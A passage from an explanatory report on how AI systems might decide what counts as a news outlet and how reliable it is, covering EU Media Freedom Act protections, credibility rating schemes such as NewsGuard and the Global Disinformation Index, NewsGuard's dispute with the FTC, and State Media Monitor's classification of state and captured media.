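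Article 18 protects articles written with AI as fully as any others, as long as the outlet reviews them as it has declared. The outlet may explain which staff review them, but it doesn't have to. The Commission ties protection to editorial responsibility, which is sensible because many newsrooms use AI for drafts and translations. But it sets no minimum for review, so an editor who skims two hundred machine-written articles a day could meet the requirement.

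### How Article 18 has worked so far

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, complained in *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026) that platforms were still not meeting their obligations six months after the Act took effect. In April the Media Board (2026), made up of national regulators, urged platforms to set up the form as soon as possible. In September the EBU's Thomas Bergmann told Pitz that platforms were still removing and hiding posts, above all TikTok, which rejected the accusation. Neither he nor the journalists' and publishers' associations that Pitz asked could name a case in which a platform had removed a registered outlet's content. The complaints may be justified, but this evidence does not confirm them.

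Critics also disagree about what is wrong with the scheme. During the negotiations, groups including Wikimedia and the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that manipulative publishers would gain a privileged status. European publishers' associations wanted regulators or press councils to make the final decision on removals, because platforms would otherwise be judging their own decisions. *Institutionalising platform dependence* (van Drunen, 2026) also criticises the platforms' role, arguing that the law risks strengthening their power over journalism by leaving the crucial procedures to them. This fits the text of Article 18, under which the company that wants to remove a post also decides whether the outlet qualifies for protection and whether its reply is convincing.

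### Are AI search tools covered?

Article 18 applies only to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover ChatGPT, which the European Commission classed on 31 August 2026 as a very large online search engine, a separate category under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A Commission spokeswoman told Pitz that Article 18 covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. X and Facebook have their own chatbots, which the Commission's guidelines do not mention.

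Extending Article 18 to chatbots would not help outlets much. The provision protects content that an outlet provides on a platform from removal or restriction under the platform's rules, and a chatbot that never retrieves a newspaper's article has not removed anything.

The Digital Services Act offers a more promising route. It requires very large search engines to assess the risks they pose, including to media pluralism, and ChatGPT must comply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. Approved researchers will be able to request data from the company. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.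 The assessments and data could show whether a system excludes whole groups of outlets, though the Act doesn't entitle any individual outlet to be cited.

An AI company could also choose to use the declarations. Platforms should publish them in machine-readable form, and an entry would be fair evidence that an outlet has a named owner and answers to someone for its work. A missing entry would mean little, because declaring is voluntary and a good newspaper in Nairobi may have no European regulator or press council to name.

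### Five hard cases

The table shows how the four definitions treat five kinds of publisher that an AI system is likely to meet.

| Publisher | Content | Function | Legal status | Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire site | Looks like news | Media, but not reporting | Varies by country | Can qualify |
| Campaign group's newsroom | Yes | Yes, if it has its own editors | Seldom on an official list | Unclear |
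| Lone reporter on a messaging app | Yes | UN yes; Council of Europe if the audience is large enough | Usually none | No form to fill in |
| Exiled outlet | Yes | Yes | Not at home, perhaps abroad | Yes, with EU oversight |
| Ministry's bulletin | Often | No | On China's list in some cases | No |

**Satire.** Facebook's Australian block removed *The Betoota Advocate*, whose stories are invented. The Council of Europe and the EU would both accept such a site as media, because entertainment is one of the purposes of media, and satirists need protection from censors. But a chatbot might repeat a joke as fact unless the site is identified as satire, and none of the four definitions makes that distinction.

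Greenpeace UK funds Unearthed, a team of journalists who investigate environmental stories. The Article 18 form defines independence as independence from states and parties, so a campaign group's newsroom could truthfully declare itself independent. But the EU excludes promotional material for private bodies, so whether the newsroom qualifies would depend on whether it is a separable section with editors who make their own decisions. A British newsroom like Unearthed would also need oversight in an EU country.

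Someone who reports alone through a Telegram or WhatsApp channel is doing journalism under the UN Committee's definition. The Council of Europe would also ask whether the reporter has tried to reach a mass audience, so a channel with 40,000 subscribers would probably count and a group chat would not. The EU accepts freelancers but requires a professional activity, normally paid in money or something else of value. This excludes a teacher who runs her town's only news page unpaid, as does the Worlds of Journalism survey. Neither Telegram nor WhatsApp is on the Commission's list of seven services, so even a paid reporter cannot make a declaration on either.

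An exiled outlet's legal status varies by country. Russia declared Meduza an "undesirable organisation" in 2023, while in Latvia it is an ordinary publisher. Such an outlet can use Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act if it accepts European oversight. Foreign grants do not disqualify it, because the required declaration concerns editorial control rather than funding. The same newsroom might not qualify if it were based in Tbilisi or London. An AI system that required a licence from the country an outlet covers would exclude the outlets that country's government most wants to silence.

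A ministry's bulletin on a flood or a new law often passes a content test, but the ministry isn't a news outlet by function, since the Council of Europe regards editorial independence as essential to media. The EU excludes information material for public bodies, and a ministry could not honestly declare itself independent of its own government. This is a poor reason for a chatbot to drop the bulletin, as it is for the results on Norland's electoral commission site. A chatbot can cite a ministry by name for what it has announced and use independent reporting to check whether the announcement is true.

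## Credibility ratings and what their criteria assume

After a system accepts a publisher as a news outlet, it still has to determine how reliable that publisher is. Checking every article is slow and expensive, so researchers, advertisers and some technology companies use credibility ratings. The four most important schemes are NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, the Global Disinformation Index and the Journalism Trust Initiative. Their criteria largely describe how a well-run American or European newspaper works.

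### NewsGuard's nine criteria

Steven Brill, a journalist, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, founded NewsGuard, which employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. The first five concern credibility and the other four transparency.

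| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors openly | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funders | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
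| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. It admits that this makes some scores less precise, but argues that partial marks are not feasible when people rate thousands of sites. If a criterion does not apply, the site gets the points anyway, so a site without advertising receives the 7.5 points for labelling advertising.

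An analyst writes a report, called a Nutrition Label, with evidence for each verdict. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks it for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every report before publication.

NewsGuard calls sites that score 75 to 99 "generally credible" and those that score 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions". It labels anything below 60 unreliable. Satire sites get a description but no score.

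### Working out a score

Suppose four reporters run a weekly site in a country where the police arrest journalists. They print nothing false, use several sources for each story, write fair headlines and carry no advertising. But they mix their opinions into their reports, never publish corrections and, for safety, don't name the owner, editor or authors. The site would earn 57.5 points (22 + 18 + 10 + 7.5), so NewsGuard would mark it unreliable.

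NewsGuard acknowledges part of this problem as a weakness of its system. It says that otherwise highly professional sites in places where journalists may be in danger will score 95 instead of 100 because they cannot name their authors. A site that must also hide its editor and owner loses 17.5 points in all, which leaves 82.5, still well above the threshold of 60. The weekly falls below 60 only because it also loses 25 points for corrections and opinion.

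A site that regularly publishes serious falsehoods but meets every other standard would lose 22 points, and failing that criterion is also a ground for failing the 18-point one. With both deductions, it would score 60 and be rated "credible with exceptions", above the truthful weekly. Real sites of this kind would seldom score so high, because an analyst would probably also fail their headlines or corrections. Still, the criteria that have little to do with truth carry enough points to rank the two sites in the wrong order.

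The same arithmetic can show how a real outlet did on the two largest criteria, worth 22 and 18 points. In June 2026 the *Washington Free Beacon*'s *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* reported that NewsGuard gives *China Daily*, an English-language paper run by the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, a score of 44.5. The other seven criteria are each worth a multiple of 2.5 points, so their total must be one too. If *China Daily* had passed both of the largest criteria, the other seven would have to supply 4.5 points. If it had failed both, they would have to supply 44.5, and if it had passed only the 18-point criterion, 26.5. None of these is a multiple of 2.5. Passing only the 22-point criterion would leave 22.5, which is a multiple of 2.5, so the score implies that *China Daily* passed that criterion and failed the 18-point one.

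If today's weights applied, *China Daily* passed the criterion on false content and failed the one on responsible reporting. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, confirmed the pass on false content to the *Free Beacon*. The score does not show how the paper did on the other seven criteria, because three different combinations of points could make up the remaining 22.5 points.

The table applies this method to other scores that the *Free Beacon* reported and to a score for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, from Wang's (2023) article for NewsGuard.

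| Outlet | Score | False content (22) | Responsible reporting (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Free Beacon | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Daily Wire | 49.5 | Pass | Fail |
| China Daily | 44.5 | Pass | Fail |
| CGTN (Chinese state television) | 44.5 | Pass | Fail |
| People's Daily (2023) | 39.5 | Pass | Fail |
| One America News Network | 22.5 | Fail | Fail |
| Newsmax | 20 | Fail | Fail |
| The Federalist | 17.5 | Fail | Fail |

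The American outlets in the table are all conservative because the *Free Beacon* chose them to make a point about bias, so their low scores do not show how NewsGuard treats conservative outlets in general.

### When nobody can disprove a claim

*China Daily* has denied the considerable evidence of human rights violations against the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, as NewsGuard notes. Skibinski gave the *Free Beacon* two reasons why *China Daily* still passed NewsGuard's criterion on false content. It did not publish false or badly misleading claims often enough to fail, and NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that, because China controls information so tightly, *China Daily* may publish false claims that nobody can disprove. He considers this standard better than guessing.

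Counting a claim as false only when published evidence contradicts it is a fair rule for judging a single claim, but it makes scores from different countries hard to compare. An American site that invents a story about a hospital faces challenges from the hospital's lawyers, local reporters and several fact-checking organisations. In a country where the government can silence all of these, evidence against the same story may never be published, so the censorship that makes an outlet less trustworthy also keeps its score from falling.

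A government-owned outlet can fail NewsGuard's criterion on false content merely for quoting its government's false claims accurately but uncritically, especially if it has no charter that lets it publish independently. But someone must still show that the claims are false.

Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, told the *Free Beacon* that it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets at all. That would avoid giving them misleading scores, but it would put *China Daily* in the same unrated category as an honest paper that no analyst has reviewed.

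### Which criteria measure accuracy

The criteria on false content, responsible reporting and headlines are mostly about accuracy and are worth 50 points together. The headline criterion may add little to the others. Results on headlines and on false content have a correlation of 0.9, according to a summary of a study of NewsGuard's database on the website of the researcher Fabio Giglietto. In effect, falsehood counts for about 32 points.

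Whether a site meets the responsible-reporting criterion can depend on its reporters' working conditions as well as their accuracy. A site can fail if it relies mainly on anonymous sources without explaining how they know what they say. A reporter in Minneapolis can usually explain that, but in a country where a leak leads to prison, even a vague description such as "an official in the port authority" may identify the source.

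NewsGuard's test for corrections combines a general standard with a particular practice. Every newspaper makes mistakes, so one that never admits any is probably hiding some. But NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year. French law has long given people named in a newspaper a right to have their reply printed, and a paper that printed such replies but no corrections of its own would fail the test. NewsGuard does guard against outlets that correct misspelt names but leave serious falsehoods standing, though someone must first have exposed the falsehoods.

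The separation of news from opinion is the criterion most closely tied to the liberal tradition. NewsGuard's version allows a site with a political line to pass if it prominently discloses that line and labels its opinion pieces, which is less strict than requiring neutrality. The *Free Beacon* lost 12.5 points partly because it did not declare its conservative perspective.

A Greek or Italian daily could lose the same points even though its regular readers have known its politics for decades. That would be harsh if they were its only readers, but a stranger who finds the paper through an AI answer doesn't know its politics, so a written declaration is more useful in AI search than on a newsstand in Athens. By contrast, if an advocacy organisation's site is open about its mission, NewsGuard can treat the criterion as not applicable and award the points.

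**Disclosure** accounts for the last 25 points. It helps readers judge motives, and they can reasonably expect a newspaper to name its owner where that is safe. But disclosure doesn't measure accuracy, since a truthful paper can be secretive and a propaganda outlet can name its editor and sign every article. NewsGuard also judges how outlets disclose. The *Free Beacon* lost another 7.5 points because it named its owner on its terms of service page, where NewsGuard thinks readers are unlikely to look.

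Some criteria are also easier to fake than others. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Heuer and Glassman (2024) watched professional journalists and members of the state parliament in Bremen, Germany, think aloud as they judged live news sites. They identified eleven criteria and considered six hard to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, sources and reputation. The other five, which include ownership, advertisements and a site's description of itself, are easier to fake.

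Heuer and Glassman also object that NewsGuard's criteria lack empirical grounding, meaning that nobody derived them from a study of how people tell reliable sites from unreliable ones. The criteria may still work well, but their weights, such as 12.5 points for corrections and 10 for headlines, rest on editors' judgement rather than experiments.

An outlet can raise its NewsGuard score substantially without changing its news coverage. If *China Daily* met all of the smaller criteria and still failed on responsible reporting, it would score 82, or "generally credible". It would have to write honest headlines, but it could go on denying what happens in Xinjiang as often as it does now. The same incentive does good at honest outlets. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after contact with its analysts.

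### Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check, an American site funded by its readers, gives each outlet a political position and a grade for factual reporting. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), which presents a dataset of news articles for misinformation research, describes the site's method as averaging four scores, for biased wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation. Three of the four concern taking sides, so a partisan paper with careful sourcing can get a poor average.

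The political scale has seven steps. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) converts them to numbers from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right) and calculates a user's political leaning by averaging the scores of the outlets the user links to.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *China Daily* page places the paper on the left, rates its factual record as "mixed", and lists it as a questionable source on the grounds that it endorses the Chinese government and promotes state propaganda. Its *Daily Source Bias Check* (2021) also rates the paper's credibility as low and lists China's press freedom rank, 176th of 180 countries, beside that rating.

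NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both warn readers about *China Daily*, but for different reasons. NewsGuard gives it a low score for failures in journalistic practice, while Media Bias/Fact Check objects mainly to whose side the paper takes. Media Bias/Fact Check also labels it "Left", which is much less useful because it places a Chinese party paper at the same point on the scale as a progressive American magazine. The Bluesky study's method would classify a user who shared only *China Daily* as left-wing, although sharing it is no evidence of that person's views on American taxes or abortion.

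### The Global Disinformation Index

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit organisation, estimates the risk that a site will carry disinformation, chiefly to steer advertising away from risky sites. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) lists the Index's 15 criteria. Nine concern articles, including whether the headline fits the story, whether the language is sensational and whether the article attacks a person or group. The other six concern the organisation behind the site, including its owners, funding and editorial principles.

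Two of the article criteria suit some media systems better than others. One is whether a story opens with a fact-based lede, the first sentence or two that state what happened. This is standard practice at American newspapers and news agencies, but in the commentary-heavy dailies of Southern Europe an accurate article may open with an argument. The other is common coverage, which treats reports of the same event in other outlets as a sign that the event is real and important. This works well in Germany, where many newsrooms would report a minister's resignation. Under a captured press, the only paper to report a minister's bribes would score badly because the others kept quiet.

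The index combines the results into a score out of 100 and sorts sites into five bands, from minimum risk (above 70) to maximum risk (below 40). It based the cutoffs on the spread of scores among 180 sites in six media markets in September 2020. A site's band therefore shows how it compares with those 180 sites, not whether it meets an absolute standard of accuracy. Sites from countries added later did not affect the cutoffs.

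### The Journalism Trust Initiative

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, started the Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies outlets instead of scoring them. The European standards body CEN published the initiative's standard in 2019. An outlet answers a questionnaire about its ownership, income, editorial rules and handling of errors, and publishes the answers. It can then pay an independent auditor to check that it does what it has declared.

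Under this certification, outlets describe themselves, as they do under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, but an outside auditor also inspects their procedures. The auditor does not check whether individual stories are true. An outlet anywhere in the world can take part, even if no foreign analyst has heard of it. But the audit takes staff time and money, so a missing certificate, like a missing Article 18 declaration, is weak evidence against a small paper.

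### Do the schemes agree?

If two schemes with different criteria reach the same verdicts, they are probably measuring something real. Pratelli and Petrocchi tested this on 31 Italian news sites, using NewsGuard's pass mark of 60 and a cutoff of 50 for the Global Disinformation Index. Both schemes passed the same 20 sites and failed the same 4, and only NewsGuard passed the other 7. The schemes agreed on 24 of the 31 sites, or 77.4%.

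NewsGuard and the index agreed on 24 of the 31 sites, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. NewsGuard passed 27 sites and the index passed 20, and two raters who gave out that many passes at random would agree on about 61% of the sites. NewsGuard also passed 7 of the 11 sites that the index considered risky. An AI company that used the pass mark as a filter would therefore treat nearly a quarter of the 31 sites differently depending on which scheme it bought.

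The disagreements mostly concerned transparency, such as whether a site declared its editorial independence, funding and ownership. The schemes agreed more on how articles were written. Pratelli and Petrocchi found this odd. One would expect more agreement on transparency, since anyone can look up whether a site names its owner. Perhaps raters differ over how visible the information must be, as the *Free Beacon*'s terms of service page suggests. The study is small, and its authors had rated the sites for the Global Disinformation Index.

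Larger comparisons are more favourable. In 2023, Lin and colleagues found that several sets of ratings corresponded closely. Agreement is probably greatest at the extremes, where a hoax site or a national news agency is easy to rate.

Rating schemes are also hard to combine because each uses its own labels. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022), a study of American politicians' statements and links, merged lists from fact-checkers and academics into a single list of 4,767 sites. To reconcile the labels, the researchers graded each site separately for accuracy, on five levels, and transparency, on three. Separate grades are better than a single total because they would show that the weekly in the worked example is accurate but secretive, which its score of 57.5 does not.

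### Which countries the schemes cover

NewsGuard says in *News Reliability Ratings* that it covers more than 35,000 sources, including websites, podcasts, television and social media accounts, and that these attract over 95% of online engagement with news. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined how NewsGuard's database of websites had developed since 2019 and found coverage and ratings fairly stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada.

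About 76% of the sources are American, according to *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, the slides for a conference talk on the same study. About a third of sources have a label for political orientation, and most of those are American. *NewsGuard* (2025), a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, the Viennese institute where Lühring works, lists the nine countries in the analysis: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, Austria, France, Italy, Australia and New Zealand.

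All nine countries whose media NewsGuard rates as national groups are rich democracies. It also rates some outlets from elsewhere, such as *China Daily*, but is far from covering the Chinese press. In 2023 it did not yet rate Austrian, Australian or New Zealand media as national groups. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), which compared Twitter users in a different set of nine countries, had no ratings for Spain, Poland or Turkey. The study used NewsGuard because other providers mostly rated only English-language outlets.

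Language does not fully explain the gaps in ratings. Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026), in *Friends as Sensors*, collected posts by English-speaking Twitter users and by the accounts they retweeted. The unrated sites these people shared most included genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India.

| Scheme | Who judges | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Its own journalists | 0–100, pass mark 60 | Mainly nine rich democracies; three-quarters of sites American |
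| Media Bias/Fact Check | Its own raters | Political position, factual record, credibility | Mostly English-language outlets |
| Global Disinformation Index | Analysts in each country | 0–100 in five risk bands | A few dozen sites per country in North America, Europe and Australia, with some in Latin America and Africa |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | The outlet, then an auditor | Certificate | Any country, volunteers only |

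Money explains much of this pattern. NewsGuard picks most sites by web traffic and has sold its ratings to advertisers. The Global Disinformation Index gave Germany's "vibrant and robust online advertising market" as one of its reasons for rating 30 sites there. Such organisations have little reason to hire analysts in a country with few online advertisers, even if its citizens badly need to know which sites to trust.

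Although the scheme is American, it evidently does not give outlets higher scores for being American. In September 2024 the average score was 77 for Germany and Austria, 71 for Italy, 65 for France and 57 for the United States, according to the Complexity Science Hub. Outlets score well for a set of newsroom habits that are common in Germany and missing from thousands of small partisan sites in the United States.

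### What a pass mark does to the results

A system that filters at 60 keeps an outlet that scores 60 and drops one that scores 59.5, though the two are almost identical. If a site with 65 points moves its owner's name from the "about" page to the terms of service, it loses 7.5 points and falls to 57.5, so the system stops using it even though its reporting has not changed.

Lühring and colleagues found that labeling news sources simply as "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" can distort research. They repeated a study of the links that politicians share, using several versions of the NewsGuard database. The results were stable across versions when they used the full scores. With the two labels, the trend could change sharply from one version to another, including a jump in Republicans' untrustworthy links after 2020.

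According to the summary on Giglietto's website, Republicans' share of untrustworthy links was 2–3% with some versions of the ratings and 8% with another. In Germany, the far-right AfD's share roughly doubled with the 2024 version, almost entirely because the tabloid *Bild* was newly rated untrustworthy. A reader of the chart would have thought the politicians had changed their linking habits.

The researchers recommend using the full score wherever possible and advise anyone comparing countries to check for national journalistic traditions. For an AI system, the full score prevents sudden exclusions, since an outlet that loses 7.5 points drops only slightly in the ranking. But the score still mixes accuracy with custom, so the truthful weekly would rank below the well-presented site that misleads its readers.

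### The complaint of political bias

Conservatives in the United States have for years accused NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets. In 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology companies that NewsGuard had rated Chinese propaganda as more credible than American publications. The *Free Beacon*, a conservative site, found that between 2015 and 2022, 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates and 6 gave to Republicans. It argues that phrases such as "in NewsGuard's judgment" leave room for those sympathies to affect the ratings.

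NewsGuard appears to have made a mistake when it called an article about voter registration software false in its Nutrition Label for the *Free Beacon*. After reporters presented web pages that supported the article, NewsGuard removed the example but did not change the score. Skibinski did not concede a factual error.

Nobody disputes that right-leaning outlets score lower on average. Angermaier and colleagues studied links shared on Twitter around the 2024 election. Among the more widely followed accounts, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets scored between 87.5 and 100, while the middle half of links to right-leaning outlets scored between 20 and 69.5. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* found that the right shared less reliable sources in all six countries that NewsGuard then covered. Both studies used NewsGuard's scores, so neither can show whether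 the gap comes from the outlets or from the raters.

NewsGuard answers that its criteria are apolitical and that many conservative outlets do well. Fox News scores 20 points higher than its left-leaning rival MSNBC. The company also took away *The New York Times*'s perfect score, as Maher reported in the trade publication *Press Gazette*. GB News, a right-wing British channel that lost points in the same round, called NewsGuard's methods "wholly untested". These cases show that the ratings do not simply follow outlets' politics, but a few well-known examples cannot rule out a smaller bias on average.

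Lühring and colleagues offer better evidence. They checked by hand for American, British and German sites missing from NewsGuard's database and found almost none with substantial traffic. The missing sites did not lean to one side, so NewsGuard does not appear to seek out bad conservative sites and overlook bad liberal ones. They think the ratings gap arises because the United States has many small, highly partisan right-wing sites without editorial procedures. Other ratings are consistent with this, and Angermaier and colleagues cite research in which ordinary people's judgements of news sources matched those of professional fact-checkers.

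This makes it unlikely that raters' politics explain most of the gap, but it is weaker evidence that the criteria themselves are even-handed. Lühring attributes these sites' failures to their lack of the procedures that NewsGuard counts. They would also fail for that reason if the criteria gave too much weight to procedures that new, small and poor outlets tend to lack. A direct test would be to have a politically mixed group fact-check a random sample of articles from left-wing and right-wing sites, with the names removed.

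The scores behind the complaint may also affect AI answers less than the *Free Beacon*'s headline suggests. Skibinski told the publication that AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American sites. Anthropic and Microsoft said they do not train models on NewsGuard data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reply.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

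The dispute has since moved to the courts. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, but the agency wanted more.

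In September 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge, on a condition that effectively prevented Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. This directly threatened NewsGuard's income, since advertisers are among its main customers.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026 with help from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). FIRE's *Complaint* (2026) maintains that the ratings are non-partisan, but argues that the FTC would be violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech even if they were partisan. A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether the ratings are biased. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation and refused to cancel it.

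In April 2026 the agency withdrew the demand, saying it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Under the settlement, the groups may not direct advertisers' money according to outlets' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard argued that this made matters worse. The next day Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a temporary order against the agency because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm.

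NewsGuard appealed at once, and at the end of June it asked the appeals court to reverse the decision, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). On 6 October a panel of the court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December, and the limits on Omnicom and the other three groups remain in force. In *A First Amendment Win*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the withdrawal of the demand but called these limits an indirect strangulation.

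## State, public and captured media

Finland's public broadcaster Yle and the Russian channel RT are both publicly funded, but only RT takes its editorial line from its government. Many people would call both state media. A chatbot that did the same would either warn readers about Yle or treat RT as an ordinary public broadcaster. Credibility ratings don't resolve this, because they mostly score newsroom practices rather than government control.

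State Media Monitor, a project of the think tank Media and Journalism Research Center, classifies outlets by who controls them. Its list is the most detailed available, and researchers who test chatbots for state propaganda already use it.

### The State Media Matrix

The classification uses three factors, which State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* defines as follows:

- **Funding:** an outlet is mainly state-funded if direct state support, such as subsidies or state advertising, makes up at least half of its annual budget.
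- **Ownership and governance:** the state is in charge if it owns most of the outlet, or if the government appoints most of the board on political grounds.
- **Editorial autonomy:** an outlet lacks it if its journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently. Statutes that bind the management and independent complaints bodies count in an outlet's favour.

Anyone with the accounts and the statutes can check the first two factors. The third is the hardest to assess, and the project relies on local experts and journalists to judge it. Together the factors produce seven models.

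| Model | Mainly state-funded | State owns or manages it | State controls coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent public | No | No | No |
| Independent state-managed | No | Yes | No |
| Independent state-funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent state-funded and state-managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Captured private | Depends on state contracts or advertising | No | Yes |
| Captured public or state-managed | No | Yes | Yes |
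| State-controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last column separates the independent outlets from the rest. A government can fund a broadcaster and appoint its board, and the broadcaster still counts as independent if ministers do not interfere in its news coverage. Captured media are outlets, public or private, whose coverage the authorities or their allies control through money, ownership or appointments. Public service media, a term many broadcasters use for themselves, have a public mandate or public funding, along with rules that protect their editors from the government. Several of the independent models can fit that description.

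Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but the Matrix has only seven models. The missing combination describes a newspaper that the government neither owns nor funds but intimidates into compliance by arresting its reporters. Such a paper may print much the same news as a captured one, but a system that relied only on the Matrix would have no entry for it.

### Four outlets, factor by factor

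**NHK**, Japan's national broadcaster, gets 95 to 96% of its revenue from viewer fees and no general government money for its domestic service, according to State Media Monitor's *Japan*, so it does not count as state-funded. It does count as state-managed, because the Prime Minister appoints all twelve governors with the consent of both houses of parliament, and the governors choose NHK's president. A minister also comments on the budget before parliament approves it. However, no more than four governors may belong to the same party, and the law forbids governors to edit programmes. The project found no documented case of the government directing NHK's domestic news in the period it reviewed, so NHK counts as independent state-managed.

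The same project classed NHK as captured in 2024, though the Prime Minister appointed its governors then too. Dragomir and Jasin (2025), in *Independence Under Siege*, the project's yearly global study, justify the upgrade partly by the absence of documented interventions since 2024, and warn that NHK is still vulnerable to self-censorship, above all on major government scandals. Self-censorship seldom leaves documents, so relying on documented interventions has the same weakness as NewsGuard's rule on false claims, under which an outlet passes until somebody produces the evidence. The finding also concerns NHK's domestic news, whereas a reader who asks a chatbot about Japan in English is more likely to get NHK's international service, which the government partly funds. The classification also does not account for NHK's privileged access to officials through Japan's press clubs.

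**State news agencies** supply reports to other outlets, so their text also appears on sites the state does not own. In 2026 the project added the national agencies of Malawi, Sierra Leone and the Gambia to its list as state-controlled, which means all three factors apply. Dragomir and Jasin explain their reasoning in more detail for Qazcontent, a state media company in Kazakhstan. Government officials appoint its board, nearly all of its money comes from the state, and its output promotes official policy.

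The state also funds and manages the Agence Ivoirienne de Presse, the official news agency of Côte d'Ivoire, but the project classes it as independent because it finds no direct interference in the news. A rule that treated every national agency as propaganda would therefore misclassify it, even though the rule would be correct for Kazakhstan.

**Azam Media**, a private Tanzanian television group, entered the list as captured private in 2025. Dragomir and Jasin cite the growing reliance of Tanzania's private media on state patronage and concessions. They describe Azam and two other groups as so intertwined with state enterprises and business conglomerates that they work in effect as informal propaganda arms. They judge the three groups together and do not show how this applies to Azam's own bulletins. Such gaps are typical of captured private media, which State Media Monitor calls the most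 difficult model to document because governments win control slowly and through intermediaries. Its typology, last updated in 2025, cites Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation while officially owning none.

**Sky News Arabia** is a joint venture between Britain's Sky Group and an Abu Dhabi investment company linked to the Emirati royal family. In 2025, State Media Monitor listed it as one of only three independent outlets in the Middle East and North Africa. The project's *State and Public Media in the Middle East and North Africa* (2026) reclassifies it as captured public media because its ownership and editorial alignment place it within Abu Dhabi's state media. Only the assessment of its coverage changed, while those of its funding and governance stayed the same. The project names no event, such as a new editor or law, to explain the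 change, so the researchers may have revised their opinion of a channel that was much the same in both years. An AI system that copied the list would have treated the channel as independent in 2025 and as a government voice in 2026.

Other ratings changed because the outlets themselves changed quickly. South Korea's KBS lost its independent rating in 2024, when a politically appointed president cancelled a major current affairs programme, and regained the highest class in 2025 after parliament reformed the broadcasting law. In the United States, the Trump administration took direct control of the agency above Voice of America in early 2025, and the project reclassified the broadcaster as state-controlled. A label on any of these outlets needs a date, which an LLM's learned assumptions about them don't include.

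### What the counts measure

Dragomir and Jasin's 2025 study covers 606 outlets in 170 countries. They class 512 of them, about 85%, as captured or controlled: 392 state-controlled, 67 captured public and 53 captured private. Of the 94 independent outlets, only 19 belong to the top class, independent public media, and 13 of those are in Europe.

The list includes only state and public media and those private outlets that the researchers consider captured. Because it leaves out the independent private press, the 85% figure does not mean that governments control 85% of the world's news. The list also counts each outlet once, whether it is a small national agency or a television network with hundreds of millions of viewers.

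Part of the apparent decline in independence comes from better mapping. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2026* (2026) lists 145 outlets in 41 countries, up from 137 a year earlier. All eight additions are state-controlled, but several are official agencies and publishers that had existed for years before the project listed them. Even without the additions, nearly all the region's listed outlets would lack independence. Of the 145, only the Ivorian news agency and a state-owned publishing house, also in Côte d'Ivoire, are independent.

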